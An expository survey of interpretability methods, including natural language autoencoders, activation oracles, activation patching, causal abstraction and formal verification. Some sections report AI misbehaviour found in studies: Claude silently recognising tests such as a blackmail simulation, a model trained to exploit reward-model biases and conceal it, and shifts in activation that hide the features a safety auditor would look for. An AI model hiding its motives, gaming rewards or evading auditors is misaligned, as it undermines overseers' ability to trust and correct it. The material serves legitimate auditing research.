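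Outside attempts to reproduce the J-lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims hold for Qwen 3.6 27B. The post *J-Lens* describes a failure on GPT-2, where the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. I give this failure less weight because GPT-2 is a small, old model and the J-lens is meant to show more than the next token.

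*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm, and classes the J-lens as a tool for finding variables. On a calendar question, for example, a good lens might show Llama's hidden total of 14, but an examiner would still need to trace the circuit to find the addition that produced it.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

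A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes this error as small as possible:

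error = |h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. Training therefore doesn't require correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows what they are.

The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before starting the reinforcement learning.

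The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This fraction was typically 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the accuracy of answers based on the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that the Claude NLAs were about 93–98% accurate on another test, where the correct answer is the true continuation of a text. A model that read the original text would probably do well on these tests too, so they don't show that an NLA reveals anything hidden.

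Editing a description gives better evidence that it captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd.

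That edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, without telling Claude to choose an odd one, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the result couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

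### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian from early in the prompt, before the user brought up vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. These examples are good evidence for the descriptions because the training data exist independently of the NLA.

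In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this, showing features for "ends with 91" at the original problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The graph confirms where the number came from, but the conclusion about deception depends on the wording of the descriptions.

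It makes sense to use an NLA to suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test, and then to check them with a circuit or an experiment. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript this way if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The audit's most important finding was that Claude sometimes recognised tests without saying so. In a simulation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude expressed no such suspicion in its written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated test awareness in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% for problems on SWE-bench Verified,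 a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for the real Claude.ai conversations sampled.

To get these figures, the researchers read descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description showed awareness of being tested. This makes the percentages sensitive to rare errors. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 200, it would flag about 22% of responses. The low figure for real use shows that such errors are much rarer in ordinary conversations. They could be more common on benchmarks, because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and might recognise a benchmark question that Claude had not identified as a test.

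No one can directly observe whether Claude thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's measure of this belief by changing things that should affect the belief. The measure rose when they strengthened the activations associated with testing and fell when they weakened them. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic also tended to lower it, though several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare tests, not as the probability that Claude thinks it is being tested.

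The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than Claude's written reasoning showed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The descriptions didn't mention Claude's suspicion even right beside the sentence where Claude stated it.

The researchers also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behaviour they already knew. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fake documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models favour this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

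Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time. Even with an NLA, agents missed the secret in at least 85% of attempts, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. When agents could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training, they found the fake ones almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA.

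### Activation oracles

An examiner who already has a question can ask an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, this took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. NLA training takes far more compute. The reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 such processors.

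Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before the activation. An examiner usually cares about questions whose answers nobody knows, so the oracle has to generalise to them from its training questions.

The question can also cue the oracle. If an examiner asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer without drawing on the activation. An NLA receives no such cue, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to about 10%. One oracle, when asked why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a reason about memorable brand names.

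Careful wording removes some of these problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed and averaged the results. This corrects for an oracle that favours whichever option comes last, but not for one that guesses from the topic.

Free-form answers have a different weakness: they can be too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' answers had this problem. The paper also describes a way to reduce made-up answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This helps against random errors, but it doesn't catch a wrong guess that the oracle repeats every time.

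### Whether a description that rebuilds the activation is true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "dog" whenever a text was about cats, and the reconstructor learned to turn "dog" into the activation for cats. The reconstruction would be excellent even though every description was false.

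Something close to this can happen in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B starting from deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA that started from normal descriptions, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were still false or implausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

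Reinforcement learning removed content that didn't help with reconstruction. When the experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement would remain if it helped with reconstruction.

False descriptions may work so well partly because they usually quote the last token correctly. An NLA trained with only the paragraph about that token still explained 67% of the variance. A high score may therefore depend mostly on a small part of the description, while the examiner is interested in the rest.

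**NLA descriptions can include invented details.** For a text about a singer whose "real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", an NLA described someone with a stage name but gave three different, wrong real names. Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of their claims. A second model could still classify the texts from these descriptions with 79–86% accuracy. The 76–93% figure may overstate the problem, because a true claim about something the open model inferred could also lack support in the text.

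Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the same weakness in their Claude NLAs. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

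The two groups disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Anthropic's Claude NLAs made false claims at a roughly flat rate during training, but the three open-model NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained made more unsupported claims as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations, not just for predicting a single one. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

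A tool can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and infer an answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because the answer may be right even if the model never represented it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs sometimes quote the surrounding text too, but can't copy all of it when it is long, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens.

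A request for a recipe doesn't mention biased reward models, so the model with a secret seems to offer a cleaner test. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, with the same knowledge in its parameters. It may have used the activation only to identify the situation and then supplied the secret from those parameters. This makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it weakens the evidence that the activation contained it.

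**Information in the wording.** The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code in which certain phrases carry information unrelated to their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the researchers found little evidence of a code. These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they might miss one in which "dog" stands for a cat, because a French translation would still mention a dog.

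In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested for that kind of code in small models, using artificial texts in which every fact was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the text that contained these codes, while true claims kept their effect. An examiner can use the same swap on a larger NLA.

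Dingeto found a different problem in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which is that the reconstruction score clearly depended more on the gist of a description than on its specific facts. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% measurably affected the reconstruction when replaced with false ones, though the method probably missed many that mattered.

A model may represent something that no existing word names, or that the verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. They found strong agreement between the NLA's descriptions and sparse autoencoder features, but this comparison only checks whether the features support what the NLA wrote, and they don't know how much it leaves out.

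Verbalizers can fail to report even ordinary facts. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, a probe recovered certain facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes similar failures, in which an oracle doesn't report a concept that is present in the activation. If a tool doesn't mention a known concept, an examiner can use a probe to check whether the activation contains it. This doesn't work for a concept that nobody has named, because there are no labelled examples to train the probe on.

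## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A label, a circuit or a written description is a hypothesis about a model until someone tests it. The simplest test is to use the explanation to predict when a unit will be active. Researchers can also remove the unit, or copy its activation from one input to another. The most demanding test checks whether a whole algorithm responds to these changes in the same way as the network. Harder tests support stronger claims, but a false explanation can pass all of them.

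### Predicting activations on new inputs

Researchers usually test a label for a neuron or feature by checking whether the label predicts activations on new text. If it does, that is evidence that the model represents something close to what the label describes, but not that the model uses it. For example, a feature can track legal language perfectly even if no later layer uses it.

### Removing a unit

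To find out whether a unit affects a model's output, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the unit's activation and observing the output. The simplest intervention removes the unit by setting its activation to zero. If the output changes, the unit affects it for that input, but the result doesn't show which operation the unit performs.

When a unit's activation is set to zero, the change in the model's output may be a side effect of the method. If the activation is usually around 10, later layers may never have received a zero from that unit during training, and may fail for that reason alone. Hadad, Katz and Bassan note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that critics have called zero an arbitrary choice for this reason. Many researchers instead substitute the unit's average activation, or its activation on another input.

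If removing a component changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous, because another component may do the same job. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They found attention heads that copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, others took over, and the model still performed well.

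Hadad and colleagues use a toy circuit to show that removing parts one at a time can mislead in the other direction as well. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The circuit's output is the XOR of all six parts. Equal parts cancel, so the output is always x₂.

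Suppose a researcher has narrowed the circuit down to v₁, v₂ and v₃, which still give the right output. The circuit would work with v₁ alone, because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other out. But removing any one of the three breaks it, so all three look essential. The pair v₂ and v₄ also gives the right output without v₁, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂.

Testing every combination of parts would avoid these mistakes, but it is impractical when there are many parts. Six parts have 64 combinations, while the number of combinations for the 16,384 neurons in one layer of GPT-J has almost 5,000 digits.

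### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers can also run a model on two inputs and copy an activation from the second run into the first, which is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. The model itself produced the copied activation, so the swap is less likely to cause damage unrelated to the unit's function. If the output changes in the way one would predict from the second input, the activation carried relevant information and later layers used it.

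How the output changes can also show what the information was. For example, the swaps by Feucht and colleagues revealed Llama's hidden total of 14.

Copying a whole activation moves everything it contains, so a change in the output may not show which part mattered. Researchers therefore often copy only the component along one direction, but this can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by copying the French activation's component along it into a run on English text. This changes the English activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the output changes. The model then appears to use this direction to represent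 the language, though it normally uses neither number for that purpose.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a good reply if the goal is to control the model, but the warning still applies for anyone who wants to verify how the model normally reaches its answers.

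### Causal abstraction

Swapping one activation tests a claim about one unit, but an algorithm has several variables that depend on one another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory for testing them together. It requires a translation from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every intervention in a stated set:

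translation of (the network's run after an intervention) = the algorithm's run after the translated intervention

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with two intermediate variables. The input is two pairs of bits. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain equal bits or both contain unequal bits. The proposed algorithm is:

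- B₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ and x₄ are equal, otherwise 0
- Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂, otherwise "no"

The network's first layer has four neurons. The first two compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and their sum, p, is 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 1 if they aren't. The last two do the same for x₃ and x₄, with the sum q. Later layers then compute:

output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

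An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no". The hypothesis is that the first two neurons hold B₁ and the last two hold B₂. To test it, a researcher can run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0 and copy in the first two neurons from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0:

| Run | First two neurons | Last two neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
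| 1, 1, 1, 0 after the swap | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this because the swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, so the two are now equal. Neither original input gives "yes", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the second input's answer.

A rival algorithm might compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. When the inputs are bits, it gives the same answers on all 16 inputs, so no test of the outputs can rule it out, but a swap can. If the first two neurons held whether x₁ and x₃ are equal, copying their values from a run on 1, 1, 0, 0 into the run on 1, 1, 1, 0 should change the answer to "yes". But both neurons are 0 in both runs, so the answer is still "no".

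A full check covers every swap. The 16 inputs give 256 swaps for each variable and 4,096 for both together. *Causal Abstraction* works through a version with three shapes instead of two bits, which has 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps for each variable and 531,441 for both. The network passes all of them because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand to implement the algorithm.

For language models, researchers have to test a sample of prompt pairs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs each prompt with a second one and compares the model's output after a swap with the algorithm's output. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

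A high score is good evidence about how the listed variables affect the output. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. This is why the example also assigns each variable its own neurons.

Swaps can also test whether an explanation has left something out. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists one such method, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs. The replacements are chosen so that the model's behaviour should stay the same if the hypothesis is right, and the test checks whether it does. Among these tests, causal scrubbing comes closest to addressing the claim that nothing else in the model matters.

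Trained networks are rarely organized as neatly as one built by hand. In a network trained on the same task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the variables. They found matching axes after rotating the layer's activations so that each new axis mixed several neurons. To find the rotation, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until the network's responses to swaps match the algorithm's. This method makes the test usable on real networks, but part of the explanation then comes from fitting the rotation.

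### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation of a model can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for every explanation that passed the standard tests.

They first looked for subnetworks that computed XOR correctly without the rest of the network, and found 85. Each subnetwork had an average of about 536 descriptions of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that gave the right result on every swap. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 successful mappings across the two.

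The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted subnetworks from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of successful mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

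These counts overstate the disagreement because they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses has fewer explanations to rule out. But the XOR network passed the swap test for two different algorithms, so more than one explanation can remain even then. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique in general.

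One of several replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works as long as the rival explanations of the network do too. But explanations that match on every tested input may still differ on others, and an examiner looking for rare behaviour may care most about those.

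Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states, or that there be a causal justification for leaving any out.

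The networks in these experiments may also have more spare capacity than a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but not significantly beyond four gates. A model that does many tasks may therefore have fewer possible explanations, but nobody has shown that it has only one.

### Interpretable features in random networks

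A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find learned concepts in it must be picking up something else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this to check sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

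They had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. They scored the descriptions with fuzzing, a test in which a language model is given a passage with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. In many settings, the scores for the random and trained networks were similar.

The descriptions of random networks can still be true. A random network gives the word "the" the same starting vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "the", and the description will be right. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to around chance.

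The scores did not reflect a difference between the features of the random and trained networks. Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented more abstract things. A high average score is therefore evidence that an autoencoder has found describable patterns, but not that the model learned them or computes with them.

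Other results are more favourable to autoencoders. Earlier work found that the scores separated trained from random networks when the transformer had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend running every such method on a random network too, to see how much of the score depends on training. They don't claim that autoencoders fail on trained networks.

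### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction was supposed to be harder to fool, because it tests interventions as well as descriptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it becomes trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Under five assumptions, a suitable mapping makes any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it:

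- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to assign separate variables to the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is possible because each input produces unique activations. An unlimited mapping can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to output the answer the mapping has already computed.

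The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used the kind of sentence Wang and colleagues had studied, such as one that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one hidden variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, even Pythia models with random weights scored 100% on the swap test, so a model can pass this version of the test without having learned the algorithm.

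A linear mapping, such as a rotation, got close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score followed the model's ability during training fairly well. But allowing only linear mappings assumes that the model represents its variables linearly, which is part of what an examiner would like to find out. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they may partly learn the task too.

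A better check tests the mapping on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the flexible mapping scored poorly. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding the model's variable for their order.

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a complicated mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives people a way to control the network. But they argue that such an algorithm doesn't explain much unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. For example, an algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two numbers should work for Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations.

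This seems like the right standard for an unfamiliar method, because an examiner who doesn't know what to expect can easily make the mapping more flexible until something fits. That mistake would be easier to detect if the examiner chose the type of mapping in advance, also fitted it to a random network, and tested it on a different kind of input from the one used for fitting.

### Rewording the input

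An explanation should also hold after small changes to the input that preserve its meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this for replacement networks from five families of open models. It compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

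In attacks that replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, which means the two lists of 20 features had eight or nine in common. This was the lowest overlap among the nine replacement networks tested, and the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.05.

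Ladner and Althoff caution that the model itself is sensitive to rewording. Its prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the cases where only one word had been replaced, so some of the changes in the features may accurately reflect changes in the model. Comparing only the rewordings that leave the prediction the same would help separate these changes from ones that don't reflect the model.

For the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff considered swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", then searched the space between the resulting activations for a point that would suppress the biological features. They found one where all four dropped out of the top eight. A small shift in activation can therefore hide the features a safety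 auditor would look for, but this point came from the search, not from an actual reworded sentence.

### What a proof can add

Attacks can find a failure, but they can't show that none exists. In principle, checking every case could rule out failures. The number of cases is finite because a model accepts a limited number of tokens and a computer stores each activation with limited precision. Nanda and colleagues were able to run their network on all 12,769 sums. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years. Checking swaps would take far longer, because every prompt would have to be paired with every other.

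A proof can cover many inputs at once if it uses the network's structure. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for guaranteeing a minimum accuracy and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees. A false explanation leads to a weak guarantee or none, but it can't produce a false one, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights.

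The main obstacle was the part of each network that no explanation covered. The proof had to assume the worst case for each of many small, apparently patternless errors, and these worst cases added up. Larger models probably contain many more such errors.

Other researchers use neural network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used one to find circuits in image networks. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and had the verifier prove that the two outputs stayed within a set distance of each other for every input in the region. They could also prove that a circuit kept working whatever values the removed parts took within a given region. Circuits found by ordinary sampling had no such guarantee, and even extremely small input changes could make them disagree with the full network.

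Stronger guarantees need more checks. For a network with n parts, finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part takes about log n checks. Finding one in which every part is individually indispensable can take about n², and the circuit may still contain two parts that only cancel each other out, as the toy XOR circuit shows. Each check can also be slow, because verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

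Most verifiers for large networks therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain the true answer but may be much too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a crude method that tracks only the range of each term will put x − x between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. Better methods avoid this mistake, but they still lose precision at each nonlinear step, and the losses build up from layer to layer.

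Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to put certified limits on the error of replacement networks. For each layer, they built a region around the activations that a sentence and its reworded versions produce, and proved how far the replacement could differ from the model anywhere in that region. In GPT-2's layer 1, the autoencoder's error was typically below 1 for every number in the residual stream, which is similar to how much rewording changes the model's own activations. The errors grew in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think they may be too large there for meaningful interpretation. Attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so the verifier's imprecision doesn't fully explain the increase.

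Training the autoencoder with these limits in mind cut the certified error by about 90% in layer 6. It also left only about 14 features active on average, making the result easier to read. But the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the list under rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself not being robust.

These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Extending them to a whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fall inside the region verified for the next layer. In GPT-2's layer 6, the verified region was about five times too small.

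## Learning a concept that people do not yet have

Researchers sometimes find a unit that they can't describe. Suppressing it changes the model's answers in a consistent way, but the inputs that activate it seem to have nothing in common. The researchers may be sorting the inputs by the wrong property, as people did with the neuron for V shapes. Or the model may be using a concept that people lack. In that case a better labelling tool won't help, because no label exists yet, and someone has to learn the concept from examples or invent a word for it.

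### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The most complete attempt so far comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing itself, without seeing human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

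They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations that helps to explain a plan. AlphaZero chooses a move by calculating many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rated worse. They then searched for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that met this condition at every step:

v · (activations in the preferred continuation) ≥ v · (activations in the worse one)

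If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers looked for difficult ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of each concept and tested it on others. Training on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, which suggests that the student learned something specific to the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

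Next they checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and calculated the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if, for any number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of those from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because the check only compares games, an idea that strong players know but seldom use could pass it.

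These filters show that a vector picks out instructive positions that are unusual in human play, but showing that AlphaZero relies on the vector would take an intervention. The thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) treats verifying that a concept influences the model as a separate stage, after locating the concept and before translating it for people.

### What the grandmasters learned

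The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, learned from puzzles instead of verbal explanations. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved one set without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles shared a concept.

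| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of rises and falls. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

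In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. Another puzzle for this concept also begins with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

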